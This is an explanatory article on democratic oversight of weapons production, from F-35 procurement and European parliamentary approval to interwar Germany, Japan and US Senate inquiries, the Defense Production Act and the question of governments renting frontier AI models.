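# AI, concentrated economic and military power, and democratic oversight of defence production

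## How elected governments oversee the making of weapons

Defence production is the design, making, buying and upkeep of weapons and military systems, including software and artificial intelligence (AI) models. In a typical democracy, companies do most of the work, a defence ministry pays them, and a parliament approves the money. Democratic oversight is the power of elected bodies, auditors, courts and the public to learn about, question, limit or stop what the military and its suppliers do. It overlaps with civilian control, the rule that elected civilians rather than officers decide on the size and use of armed force. A country can have firm civilian control but weak democratic oversight, for instance if a president commands the generals and parliament hears about decisions on weapons only after they are made.

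AI matters to the oversight of weapons production because only a few companies can build the most capable models, and because such models might let a few officials do what once required the cooperation of many people. Understanding how a democracy ordinarily buys weapons makes both issues easier to judge.

### One aircraft, from stated need to upkeep

The F-35, a stealth fighter, is the US Department of Defense's largest purchase. The department now expects to spend about $536.3 billion to acquire it, and a little under $2 trillion in total with upkeep, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026).

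Every weapons purchase begins with a stated need. Officers and officials write these statements, and other officers check them. The F-35 began in the 1990s, when the Pentagon wanted a relatively affordable stealth fighter in three closely related versions, for the Air Force, the Navy and the Marine Corps. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, records that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, approved the plan for the jet's current upgrade in March 2017. The council could have sent the plan back. Elected politicians have little part in this stage, although much of the later cost follows from it. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, still lists overly prescriptive requirements among the causes of late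 weapons. The Pentagon began to overhaul its requirements process in November 2025.

Congress can also refuse to fund weapons. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and authorises procurement spending, and a separate appropriations act provides the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Congress considers requests such as the Biden administration's for fiscal year 2025, which sought $12.4 billion for the F-35, enough for 68 aircraft. Its members can also seek more than the Pentagon requests. The Pentagon's 2026 request cut money for the Navy's planned F/A-XX fighter and the Air Force's E-7A radar aircraft, and members of Congress proposed their own increases while considering it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon needs specific permission to commit to a supplier for several years at once, and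 the programme must show substantial savings, stable funding and a design that is unlikely to change much.

The buyer is strongest at the contract stage. In 1996 the Pentagon paid Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build and fly two demonstration aircraft each. In October 2001 it chose Lockheed Martin as the prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract for a weapon and hires the other firms that work on it. Until then the Pentagon could turn down either design and still get a fighter, but afterwards it had only one source for the airframe.

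Testing should give officials a reason to stop or repair a weapon before they buy it in quantity. F-35 production, however, continued while the jet was being tested. The Pentagon's independent testing office let operational tests begin in December 2018, when the jet had 873 unresolved deficiencies, 13 of them serious enough to affect safety or combat capability. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had built more than 990 aircraft, so a bad test result could add to the cost of repairs but could hardly undo the purchase.

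In July 2023, Pentagon officials began refusing delivery of new F-35 jets because the software for a hardware upgrade was unfinished. A year later they began accepting them again, with a reduced version of the software that was suitable for training. *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (Forecast International, 2025) cites GAO's finding that they did so partly to avoid leaving more than 100 jets, worth about $9 billion, parked at the contractor's plant. In 2024 the aircraft arrived 238 days late on average, and the Pentagon kept paying incentive fees for on-time delivery, according to GAO (2025).

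Upkeep is the longest and most expensive stage of a weapon's life. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the US jets could fly at least one of their missions 44 percent of the time in fiscal year 2025, down from 67 percent in 2021. The contracts of 2020 to 2023 paid Lockheed Martin extra for readiness, but they set the targets well below what the armed services required. They also let the two sides adjust the measured rate for causes outside the company's control. GAO found that the adjustments followed the contract and moved the company to a higher payment level in 19 of 39 performance periods. The company collected over $55 million in fees for full readiness, instead of the roughly $30 million it would have earned at the unadjusted rates.

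Programme officials told GAO that the targets were so low partly because the contractor has "a lot of leverage in negotiations". When the Pentagon's inspector general recommended tying the next contract to the services' requirements, the department disagreed and added that it could not alter the contract without lengthy negotiations. By this stage the government can still withhold a fee, but it can't easily drop the supplier.

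### The levers of oversight and what each depends on

The United States has unusually elaborate arrangements for overseeing weapons production. Lunn (2023), looking back on two decades of transition in Europe, describes democratic control of the military as a process in which each country adapts basic principles to its own circumstances. *Parliamentary Oversight of National Defence Industry* (Jasutis, Fuior and Tagarev, 2022) is the fullest comparison of how parliaments deal with arms makers. It draws on a survey of delegations to NATO's Parliamentary Assembly, which received 14 replies. Parliaments have much the same powers everywhere but differ a good deal in how often they use them.

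Parliaments oversee weapons production most directly through spending. Several must approve each large purchase individually, above a threshold of €5 million in North Macedonia, €25 million in Germany and €50 million in Bulgaria. This review can be very detailed. The German Bundestag's Budget Committee agenda, *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung*, lists 115 mobile field kitchens as a separate item. The same procedure gives the committee real control over purchases of new weapons. In February 2026 it approved first orders of about €270 million each from the companies Helsing and Stark for loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area before they dive on a target. Those were the first orders under a €4.4 billion framework, according to the trade newsletter Großwald's *Signal No. 2 · Bundestag loitering-munition* (2026). The committee capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new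 vote for anything beyond that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026).

This power depends on the committee having time to study contracts and the army having other suppliers. By 7 November 2026 the committee had decided 68 such submissions that year, and the government planned 38 more by the end of December, according to Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026). Few members can study a weapons contract closely at that pace. The head of the procurement office reopened the argument over the threshold in 2025, and Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025) described a parliament struggling to decide how much say to give up. A refusal also has to be believable. With two drone makers under contract, the committee can hold back an order from one and the army may still get drones, a freedom Congress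 does not have with the F-35.

Legislation is slower but has broader effects. GAO had recommended since 2016 that the Pentagon manage the F-35's upgrade as a separate programme, so that its rising cost would be visible. By the time Congress wrote a version of this into the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, the estimated cost had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion. Most NATO countries have no statute specifically for the defence industry and rely on general trade and procurement law. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union creates a large exception by letting member states set aside the usual procurement rules where their essential security interests require it. The effect of such a law depends on who decides what security requires, which is usually the ministry.

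Parliaments learn about weapon programmes from audits, tests, hearings and the reports that ministries owe them. GAO's 2026 assessment covers 104 of the costliest US weapon programmes, on which the Pentagon expects to spend over $2.4 trillion. GAO found that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Parliaments need specialist staff to produce such assessments, but auditors still rely on the executive's records. The Pentagon did not issue its comprehensive cost reports for fiscal year 2024, which officials attributed to a missing multi-year plan in the budget request, so GAO had to use figures from December 2023 for some programmes. The F-35 office gave GAO three different versions of the spreadsheet it used to calculate incentive fees. The office has also been counting F-35 parts using data that contractors gave officials during site visits.

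Oversight also requires people who understand the technology, and staffing is a weak point. Most programmes in GAO's survey reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most had not replaced staff who left. Findings also do not always lead to action. By March 2026, the Pentagon had carried out 14 of the 46 recommendations that GAO had made on F-35 upkeep since 2014.

In half of the European countries that answered Jasutis and colleagues' survey, the defence committee had no specific powers over the defence industry, and in most of them committees discussed the industry at most twice a year. The exception was Britain, where two committees discussed it monthly. Pressure from members of parliament can still work. Norwegian members inquired into a Russian attempt to buy Bergen Engines, which supplies engines to Norwegian and allied navies, and the government blocked the sale.

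Many legislatures can question or reject candidates for senior security posts. The US Senate, for example, confirms the secretary of defense. None of the 14 delegations reported having a role in choosing the heads of defence companies. How much influence parliaments gain from their say over appointments depends on whether the person appointed really makes the decisions and on where that person hopes to work next. Six of the countries restrict officials from taking jobs in defence companies for a time after they leave office.

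Courts and the press can also provide oversight from outside the ministry. A losing bidder can challenge an award, and a company excluded by an official can ask a judge whether the exclusion was legal. But judges can act only when someone with a right to sue brings a case, and they are often reluctant to second-guess a ministry on military secrets. Journalists need documents or people willing to talk, and both are scarce in this field, where even the paper on the German field kitchens was marked restricted.

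### Two kinds of concentration

Power over defence production can be concentrated in suppliers or in the executive. Supplier concentration means that a few companies provide most of what the military needs. Executive concentration means that a president, minister or small staff can make decisions without the legislature's consent. The two can conflict, and reducing one can increase the other. Critics of the arms trade often treat them as the same problem, as if whatever benefits a company always benefits an official.

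A parliament that wants its ministry to stand up to a dominant supplier might let the ministry switch contractors quickly, sign contracts without a vote, or exclude a firm on security grounds. The US Defense Production Act already lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other orders. Each of these powers would have helped the officials who found Lockheed Martin so hard to bargain with. But each also lets the executive act before explaining its decision, and a minister can use it against a company that has only raised an inconvenient objection.

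Line-by-line approval lets parliament control a minister closely, but it may also protect established suppliers, because a large company can wait out a year of committee votes more easily than a new one can. Afina (2023), in *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*, accepts that lengthy procurement procedures hamper governments but defends them because they keep defence matters under democratic control. Afina is more worried about private power, and argues that the data held by a handful of companies practically puts them on a par with states. That goes too far, since a state can cancel a contract, change the law or prosecute, and a software company can do none of these things. The comparison is accurate, though, when a ministry that has lost its own expertise negotiates with these companies.

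Public ownership removes the private supplier, but it may not strengthen parliamentary oversight. Jasutis and colleagues expected to find stronger oversight where the state owns the arms industry, and found no evidence for it. Britain, where the industry is mainly private, had some of the most active committees. Fourteen replies are too few to settle the matter, but they are evidence against the assumption that a parliament controls whatever its government owns. Oversight was closer where the armed forces relied more on domestic industry.

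### What a frontier model is, and why armies rent them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can help with intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, logistics and much civilian work. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its answers. Training occupies large data centres full of specialised chips, often for months.

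Few organisations can train the largest AI models. The best chips come from a short supply chain and the US government restricts their export, so access to computing power has become a matter of "sovereign concern", as Davutoğlu puts it in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*. A developer must also pay for chips, electricity and many failed experiments before it has anything to sell. People who know how to run training on this scale are scarce, and a civil service would struggle to match their salaries.

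A rich state could build its own AI model, but it usually pays for access to a commercial one, because civilian customers already cover most of the cost and a government model might be out of date by the time it was ready. The company normally keeps the weights and continues to change the product. A ministry that rents a model therefore loses access if either side ends the agreement, whereas an air force that falls out with Lockheed Martin still has its aircraft.

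Frontier models may therefore concentrate both economic and military power. Few companies supply them, and Davutoğlu argues that these companies' growing ties with security agencies tend to bring executive coordination, classified evaluation and less transparency. She does not measure this tendency, so the case has to rest on what governments and companies have done.

To assess oversight in any period, we need to ask who could decide alone to make a weapon, who could find out about it, and who could stop it. No single office could decide on the F-35 alone, and auditors have found out a great deal about the program. Stopping it is harder because, although Congress can cut next year's order, the armed services already fly more than 800 of the jets and still need someone to supply parts for them.

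## Arms makers and governments from Krupp to the Second World War

Between the two world wars, many people in democracies believed that arms makers caused wars to sell weapons. A related belief was that a country whose weapons come from a few large companies will eventually lose elected control of its armed forces. Germany, Japan and the United States all had concentrated arms industries, but their politics diverged widely. By 1941 Germany was a dictatorship, Japan's army could bring down a cabinet by refusing to nominate an army minister, and US senators were touring army camps to find out why the camps had cost so much.

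### Germany

Krupp, a family-owned steel firm in Essen, was the most famous arms maker of the German Empire. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, voted on the military budget, but the army answered to the emperor. Deputies could still embarrass a supplier, as Karl Liebknecht, a Social Democrat, did in April 1913 when he told the Reichstag that Krupp's Berlin office had been paying army officials for confidential information. Courts convicted several people, but Krupp remained a leading supplier.

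After Germany's defeat in 1918, the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production and Krupp turned mainly to civilian goods. In 1925 the main German chemical companies merged to form IG Farben, the other industrial giant of the period. IG Farben had invested heavily in making petrol from coal. This petrol cost far more than imported oil, so the company had a strong interest in state support.

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 without a majority in parliament, and an election followed on 5 March. On 16 February Hermann Göring, the president of the Reichstag, sent Gustav Krupp a telegram inviting him to a meeting on 20 February, where the chancellor would explain his policies (Mazal Library, *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*). Hitler told the guests that private enterprise "cannot be maintained in the age of democracy" (quoted in Bush, 2014, *February 20*). According to a report of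 the speeches in Krupp's private files, the guests also heard that this election would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred. In *Memorandum by Gustav Krupp Concerning His Statement to Hitler*, Krupp (1933) noted that he had expressed the gratitude of about 25 industrialists.

Accounts differ on how much the industrialists who met Hitler on 20 February 1933 contributed. The banker Hjalmar Schacht proposed a fund of 3 million Reichsmarks, according to Nuremberg testimony reproduced by PHDN (1945). Bush writes that the guests contributed that sum, but Wikipedia's *Secret Meeting of 20 February 1933* gives the recorded total as 2,071,000. In *Affidavit concerning a meeting of industrialists with Hitler in February 1933*, the IG Farben director von Schnitzler (1945) estimated his company's share at about 10 percent but knew of no evidence that it had paid. Historians have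 since traced a payment of 400,000 Reichsmarks from IG Farben.

The presiding judge at Nuremberg doubted that the testimony about Schacht proved more than a meeting and a decision to raise an election fund. The remark that the election would be the last is more damaging, because the guests heard it before they contributed.

The Nazis and their allies won a narrow majority in the March 1933 election. Later that month the Reichstag, with its Communist members under arrest or in hiding, passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws and borrow money without parliament. Parliament therefore lost control of military spending before large-scale rearmament began.

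### The dispute over big business and Hitler

Communist writers in the 1930s described Hitler as the tool of big business, and some later historians agreed. They could point to the February meeting and to a November 1932 petition in which a group of businessmen and landowners asked President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor.

Henry Turner challenged this view in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985), drawing on years of research in company archives. He found that before 1933 large firms gave most of their political money to the Nazis' conservative rivals, while the Nazi party relied mainly on members' dues and admission charges at its meetings. A few magnates, such as the steelmaker Fritz Thyssen, backed Hitler early, but most leaders of the largest companies, including Gustav Krupp, did not. Turner attributed Hitler's appointment to the intrigues of politicians around Hindenburg.

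Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), regards the February meeting as undeniable evidence that big business helped Hitler establish his dictatorship. This is compatible with Turner's main finding, since Hitler was already chancellor when the industrialists paid. Turner's critics have a stronger argument when they point to the employers who had earlier attacked the republic's unions and welfare spending and preferred government by decree. Those employers weakened parliament, though most hoped that a conservative would benefit.

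Once rearmament began, the companies had less and less say over its direction. They made large profits, but the government rationed the foreign currency and raw materials they needed. Tooze calculates that German military spending rose from about 1 percent of national output in 1933 to nearly 20 percent in 1938. The government kept much of the early spending out of the published budget by paying arms makers with bills drawn on a shell company, the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft. The central bank promised to exchange these bills for cash, and they came to about 12 billion Reichsmarks by 1938.

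In 1936 Hitler ordered that the army and the economy be ready for war within four years, and put Göring in charge of the Four-Year Plan. The plan aimed to replace imports with German substitutes, including synthetic fuel and rubber. IG Farben gained most from it, and one of the company's senior managers, Carl Krauch, helped to run it. Industry shaped policy from inside the government, but only because its products suited a goal Hitler had already set.

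In July 1937 Göring founded a state company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, to smelt low-grade German iron ore. The Ruhr's private steelmakers considered the ore uneconomic and did not want a state competitor. In August their leaders met to agree on a written protest. Göring, whose agents had been listening to their telephone calls, warned several firms by telegram that he might treat opposition as sabotage. Krupp and others backed down, and the protest collapsed. In *War and Economy in the Third Reich* (1994), Richard Overy sees the dispute as a decisive defeat for heavy industry.

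*The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (2006), by Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner, argues that historians have exaggerated how far the Nazi state compelled firms. It describes firms that refused government contracts without punishment, and officials who had to offer subsidies or guaranteed prices to get factories built. Companies could therefore bargain over terms, but there is little sign that they could change the purpose of the orders. In 1948, American judges made a similar distinction when they acquitted the directors of Krupp and IG Farben of planning aggressive war but convicted many of them of using forced labour or plundering occupied countries.

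### Japan

Japan's army escaped elected control through the constitution and the rules for appointing ministers. Under the constitution of 1889 the emperor commanded the armed forces, and the general staffs advised him on operations without going through the cabinet. Only officers could serve as army and navy ministers, and for much of the period they had to be on active duty. A prime minister who lost his army minister therefore needed the army's help to replace him.

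The army used this power in December 1912. It wanted two more divisions, the cabinet refused to pay for them, and the army minister, Uehara Yusaku, resigned. The army failed to recommend a successor, so the whole cabinet had to resign, according to the National Diet Library's *The Issue of Increasing the Army by Two Divisions*. The army's conduct caused a public outcry, and in 1913 a new government opened the posts to officers who had left active service. The public and parliament could still punish a cabinet for corrupt arms deals. In 1914 a scandal over bribes that the German company Siemens had paid to naval officers brought down the new government too, as the National Diet Library recounts.

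The requirement for active officers returned in 1936. In January 1937 the emperor asked a general, Ugaki Kazushige, to form a cabinet. Army officers objected to his suspected part in an abortive coup and his close ties with the political parties and the zaibatsu, the family-owned conglomerates that dominated much of Japanese business. Three senior officers decided not to recommend anyone as army minister, and Ugaki gave up after four days. The military then often used the rule to topple cabinets or stop them from forming, according to the National Diet Library's *Stillbirth of the UGAKI Cabinet*. In July 1940 the army minister resigned and the army again withheld a successor, which ended the cabinet of Yonai Mitsumasa.

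The rule was only part of the reason civilian control was lost. Party politicians led most cabinets between 1924 and 1932, and army leaders had reluctantly prepared for civilian ministers. But successive prime ministers chose to manage the army through cooperative generals instead of changing the law. That informal arrangement failed in 1931, when army officers seized Manchuria without the cabinet's approval, and the politicians had nothing stronger to replace it with.

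Japanese officers also moved into the offices that planned the economy, though civilians gained no comparable authority inside the army. *The Soldier's Paths toward Public Administration in Modern Japan* (Shimizu, 2013) traces the decrees that allowed officers to do this. The early decrees made exceptions for particular posts, as at the Resources Bureau in 1927. By the time of the Planning Bureau in 1937, the decrees followed a standard form, which later applied to the Ministry of Munitions as well.

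The zaibatsu were in a weak position to lead any of this. Radical nationalists believed the conglomerates had corrupted party politicians with money, according to *Japan's Shōwa Restoration Movement*. In early 1932, members of one such nationalist group murdered a former finance minister, Inoue Junnosuke, and then Dan Takuma, the head of Mitsui, according to HistoryNet. Naval officers and army cadets killed the prime minister that May. The established zaibatsu began to cooperate in building defence industries as the military gained the upper hand and arms spending rose, according to Hane and Perez.

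Cooperation was profitable for the conglomerates. The navy's spending on ship construction more than doubled, from 78 million yen in 1933 to 176 million in 1935, and Mitsubishi's shipyards filled with orders. But in 1939 the government took away company boards' right to set dividends, and in 1943 their right to appoint managers. The conglomerates supplied the equipment and profited from the move to war, but the army made the main decisions. *Planning for War* attributes that move to elite army staff officers, with help from naval officers and civil servants.

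Much of the concentration of ownership in Japan seems to have come during the war, after the army had regained its veto over cabinets. In 1937, nine of the largest zaibatsu held about 15 percent of the paid-in capital of Japanese companies. By 1945, three of them held 22.9 percent of the assets of all Japanese stock companies, according to FindLaw's *Zaibatsu and “Keiretsu”*. The two measures may not be identical, but the gap between the figures is large.

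### The Nye Committee

American suspicion of arms makers led to a Senate inquiry in 1934. The Senate gave a special committee of seven members the power to subpoena witnesses and company papers, and told it to consider whether the government should have a monopoly on weapons production. Its chairman, Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, opposed American involvement in foreign wars. He promised to show that war was a matter of profit for the few. Over 18 months the committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and the industrialist Pierre du Pont, according to the U.S. Senate's *Merchants of Death*.

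According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the Senate committee found large profits from the First World War but little support for the theory that arms makers had conspired to draw the United States into it. All seven members accepted that the evidence did not show companies starting wars by themselves, but they found that almost every American arms company they examined had at times used favours and commissions abroad that amounted to bribery. The U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) quotes a vice president of Electric Boat, which sold submarines to Peru, complaining that American diplomats had hurt sales by reconciling Peru with Chile.

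The committee did its best work on warships. It heard 67 witnesses from nine companies, and its findings appear in the U.S. Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936). Builders made profits of 21.8 to 36.9 percent on the seven ships for which the committee had figures. The Navy was unaware of these profits because it had never examined the builders' costs and had no staff to do so. Naval officers had been telling Congress that the profit on the cruiser *Chester* was $983,000, but the builder told the committee it was $2,946,706.

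Competition did not make up for this missing information. In 1933 the Navy placed orders worth $130 million, and the senators found no hard competition for any of them except possibly the submarines. Even for the submarines, one company held all the patents and would not tell its rival what they would cost to use. Two shipbuilders had written down the names of the low bidders weeks before the bids were opened. The senators suspected collusion but could not prove it.

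In 1934 Congress tried to cap profits on warships at 11.1 percent of cost. The Treasury would check the accounts only after each ship was finished, three or four years after work began. Its auditors would then have to sort through thousands of old vouchers and decide how much of a shipyard's general expenses belonged to the naval work. Shipbuilders and their suppliers had already met to agree on how to calculate those expenses. One supplier told the others that if they all used the same rules, the tax office would find it hard to reject them.

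The Navy benefited from the relationship as well. The committee saw signs that naval officers used the shipbuilders to lobby for a larger fleet. Three shipbuilders secretly paid William Shearer to attend the 1927 Geneva naval disarmament conference, where they had cruiser orders worth $53.7 million at stake. Shearer testified that an admiral had urged him to go. The shipbuilders and the Navy had the same interest, and both gave the elected Congress poor information.

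The senators agreed on strict regulation but divided four to three on public ownership. The majority wanted government plants to build all warships and make guns, shells and armour. It could point to savings at the government's Frankford Arsenal, which had underbid every steel company on 35 of 71 orders for shells, though the bids were only a rough guide to the arsenal's costs. The minority replied that towns with government plants would press for full production regardless of what the country needed. This objection is serious because a member of Congress can lobby for a public shipyard as easily as for a private one. The majority left out aircraft because their design was changing too fast, much as governments today prefer to rent AI models because they might soon be out of date.

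The committee also worried about the power of the executive. The War Department had written bills for the next war that would let the president fix prices and wages, take over property and suspend laws, and it had also proposed a draft that could put working men under military orders. The U.S. Senate's *Report on War Department Bills S. 1716-S. 1722 Relating to Industrial Mobilization* (1936) predicted that these powers would control workers but not profits, because industry had better information than the officials who negotiated with it and the government could not run the factories without the companies' managers. The senators warned that a war might lead to a dictatorship under military control, and suggested a national referendum on conscription for service abroad.

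The committee had kept its funding through a year and a half of questioning the country's richest bankers and manufacturers. It lost that funding early in 1936, after Nye suggested that Woodrow Wilson had withheld information from Congress when it considered declaring war in 1917. The accusation against a dead president of their party infuriated Democratic senators. Congress never nationalised the arms industry, but the hearings encouraged it to pass three neutrality acts that restricted dealings with countries at war.

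### The Truman Committee

Harry Truman, then a little-known Democratic senator from Missouri, proposed a narrower inquiry in February 1941, just after Congress approved more than $10.5 billion for defence. He feared that contracts would go to large companies and to friends of officials. The Senate agreed unanimously and gave him a seven-member committee and $15,000. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*, Truman first read the records of a controversial Civil War congressional committee and decided to act as a "benevolent policeman". He asked the public for facts about waste, and thousands of people wrote in.

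The committee first visited nine of the camps where the army housed recruits and found that most had gone over budget. At Camp Blanding in Florida, the contractor had doubled its profits by hiring subcontractors in breach of its contract. The army responded by changing how it awarded contracts. Costs also rose at munitions plants. The army had based its estimate for two plants in Tennessee on labour and material costs from the First World War, and the estimate rose from $20 million to $51 million in five months, according to TIME's *Building More Dirt*.

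Aircraft engines were a harder case because the army's own inspectors contributed to the problem. Wright Aeronautical made engines for military aircraft. An army inspector told the committee that when he objected to rough bearings, he was told that nobody could be too choosy in wartime. Another official testified that workers took apart three engines that were ready for shipment and found that no aircraft could have used them. Employees said managers deliberately misplaced paperwork identifying bad parts. Some army officials called writing to elected politicians about such things "insubordination". An army court later convicted three officers of neglect of duty.

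A similar case began, according to an investigator named Irvin, when the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser was asked why a new ship had broken apart and blamed steel from Carnegie-Illinois. Within hours Irvin was on his way to Pittsburgh, where a foreman brought out the records in his kitchen and showed how the company falsified them, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Keeping Watch on the Home Front*. Both cases depended on people inside the plants who were willing to talk to a senator's staff, because an audit of the official inspection papers would have found nothing wrong with the steel.

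Critics in the White House and Congress wanted to close the Truman Committee after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, but it continued until 1948 under Truman and three later chairmen. TIME counts 432 hearings, 1,798 witnesses and 51 reports, and mentions savings of up to $15 billion. The savings figure was Truman's own estimate, according to HistoryNet, and nobody can say how much waste there would have been without the committee.

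The committee avoided addressing allegations that military contractors refused to hire Black workers, and critics accused it of protecting a Democratic senator who had accepted a swimming pool from a contractor. Its reports also encouraged Roosevelt to centralise production under a new agency, the War Production Board. Many of the board's officials took a dollar a year from the government while large companies kept paying their salaries. The committee then criticised this arrangement, arguing that such men could not help favouring their own industries.

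### Prices, profits and the largest firms

The Nye Committee had followed a lawsuit over ships that Bethlehem Steel built in the First World War. The government called the prices fraudulent. A court-appointed examiner found an average profit of about 22 percent of cost, but no fraud, because officials had known the prices were high and had signed the contracts anyway. In February 1942 the Supreme Court also decided for Bethlehem. It added that if the country needed protection from war profiteering, Congress would have to provide it.

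That April, Congress allowed officials to reopen contracts after the work was done. The Office of Price Administration was setting ceilings on civilian prices, but ceilings worked badly for weapons that nobody had mass-produced before. A company might quote a fair price for its first hundred engines and make an enormous profit on the next ten thousand, as its workers became faster. Officials came to review all of a company's war business for the year together, which reduced the old difficulty of dividing expenses among contracts. They then decided what profit was reasonable, given the firm's efficiency and risk, and recovered the rest through refunds or lower prices.

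This procedure, called renegotiation, recovered around $10 billion, although high wartime taxes would have taken much of that anyway. It worked better than the Nye Committee had expected any profit control to work. The first version of the law did not define excessive profit, which gave officials wide discretion. Congress later set out factors for them to consider and let companies appeal to the Tax Court. The Supreme Court upheld the system in 1948.

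Renegotiation limited what large companies earned per order, but not their share of the orders. The Smaller War Plants Corporation, a federal agency for small manufacturers, reported in *Economic Concentration and World War II* (1946) that 100 companies had received two-thirds of the about $175 billion in prime contracts awarded from June 1940 to September 1944. Thirty-three of them had received about half of the total. The large companies passed on some of the work to subcontractors, but Truman's campaign for small business had largely failed, because the military wanted huge quantities quickly and large manufacturers already had the engineers and the factories.

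### Whether concentration by itself destroys civilian control

The American evidence is enough to refute the strict form of the claim. A hundred companies held most of the war contracts, but voters still elected a new Congress in 1942 and again in 1944, senators continued to expose defective engines, and the government took back part of the companies' profits.

Japan does not support the claim either. The army could veto cabinets before the wartime growth of the zaibatsu, and it used that veto against a general partly because he was too close to the zaibatsu. Germany offers the best evidence for the claim, because industrialists there paid to help end elections. But Krupp made few weapons in early 1933. Its owner could help Hitler because he was rich and led the main industrial association, not because the army depended on his guns.

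Differences in legal authority fit the three cases better. The German cabinet gained the power to spend without parliament, and the Japanese army could prevent a government from forming, whereas the US Congress kept its power to control spending and summon witnesses. Three countries are too few to prove that this was decisive. The United States also had an older democracy and fought far from its own cities, which both made it easier to tolerate criticism in wartime.

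A weaker version of the claim is well supported. The few companies that supplied the US Navy overcharged it, lobbied for a bigger fleet and knew far more about costs than the officials who paid them. But most large American military suppliers of the 1930s sold mainly to civilians and could return to that business when a war ended. When Dwight Eisenhower warned of a military-industrial complex in 1961, he was referring to companies that had kept making weapons in peacetime.

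## The permanent arms industry and the rules written for it, 1945 to 1989

After the Second World War, most American weapons makers went back to civilian goods and military spending fell steeply, as it had after earlier wars. The Korean War ended that pattern. US military spending more than tripled between 1950 and 1953, and it stayed high because the government expected to face the Soviet Union for decades. Jet bombers, long-range missiles and nuclear submarines took years to develop and had no civilian buyers, so the companies that made them needed government orders in peacetime too.

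Army arsenals and navy yards had once designed many American weapons, but Eisenhower preferred to rely on companies. As army chief of staff in 1946, he wrote that the armed forces could not have won the war alone, and as president he encouraged private firms to lead in developing weapons, according to *Ike Was Wrong* (2021), a Breaking Defense essay by Bill Greenwalt, a former Senate and Pentagon official. Congress therefore had to oversee an industry that would not disband in peacetime. Lawmakers added controls one at a time, usually after something had gone wrong.

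### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, three months after the Korean War began. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) traces the law to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which had let Roosevelt direct industry. The new law had seven parts, called titles.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of all others. Suppose a factory makes bearings for an airline, an army truck and a missile. If the truck order has the ordinary priority rating, DO, and the missile order has the higher one, DX, the factory must supply the missile first, the truck second and the airline last. It can refuse a rated order only on limited grounds, and the law protects it from liability for what it does to comply. The Pentagon uses this power routinely, putting a rating in virtually every eligible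 contract. Title I also lets the president allocate scarce materials among users, which no president has done since the end of the Cold War. In 2026, officials threatened to use the Act against an AI company.

Title III lets the president pay for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy. During the Korean War, the government used such promises to expand the production of aluminium and titanium. Under current law, the president must normally find that industry can't otherwise meet the need in time. Purchases and subsidies totalling more than $50 million for one shortage require an act of Congress, although the president can waive this requirement in an emergency.

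Four other titles let the president requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labour disputes and restrict credit. In April 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike without using the Act's procedure for requisitioning property, which his lawyers argued was too slow. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to seize the mills. Congress let all four titles lapse in 1953.

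Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers. With the president's approval, rival companies can make agreements for national defence that might otherwise break antitrust law. The president can also set up a reserve of business executives for government service in an emergency. Eisenhower created one in 1956, little more than a decade after the Truman Committee criticised the dollar-a-year men. No unit of the reserve is active today.

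Congress kept some control by making most of the Act temporary. It has renewed the powers at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and each renewal has been a chance to amend them. The threat of expiry is limited because the government can turn to other laws. It used them to give its orders priority when the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. The president signed the latest extension in September 2026 as part of a stopgap spending law, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

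Congress also created a Joint Committee on Defense Production to review how presidents used the Act, but stopped funding it in 1977. The banking committees still oversee the Act because in 1950 it dealt with prices and credit. They receive a yearly report on priority orders and notice of large Title III projects. Congress has widened the legal definition of "national defense" beyond the armed forces and the atomic programme to include energy, space, homeland security and disaster relief. Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have used this growing definition to subsidise favoured industries. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would allow priority orders only in declared emergencies. It would also let the executive approve large Title III purchases without an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's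 *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

### The atomic programme

The majority of the Nye Committee had wanted the government to own the arms industry. The United States came closest to that with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members needed the Senate's approval. In January 1947 the army handed over to the commission the bombs, the material for them and the plants that made the material. Private companies could not own any of these or hold patents on atomic weapons.

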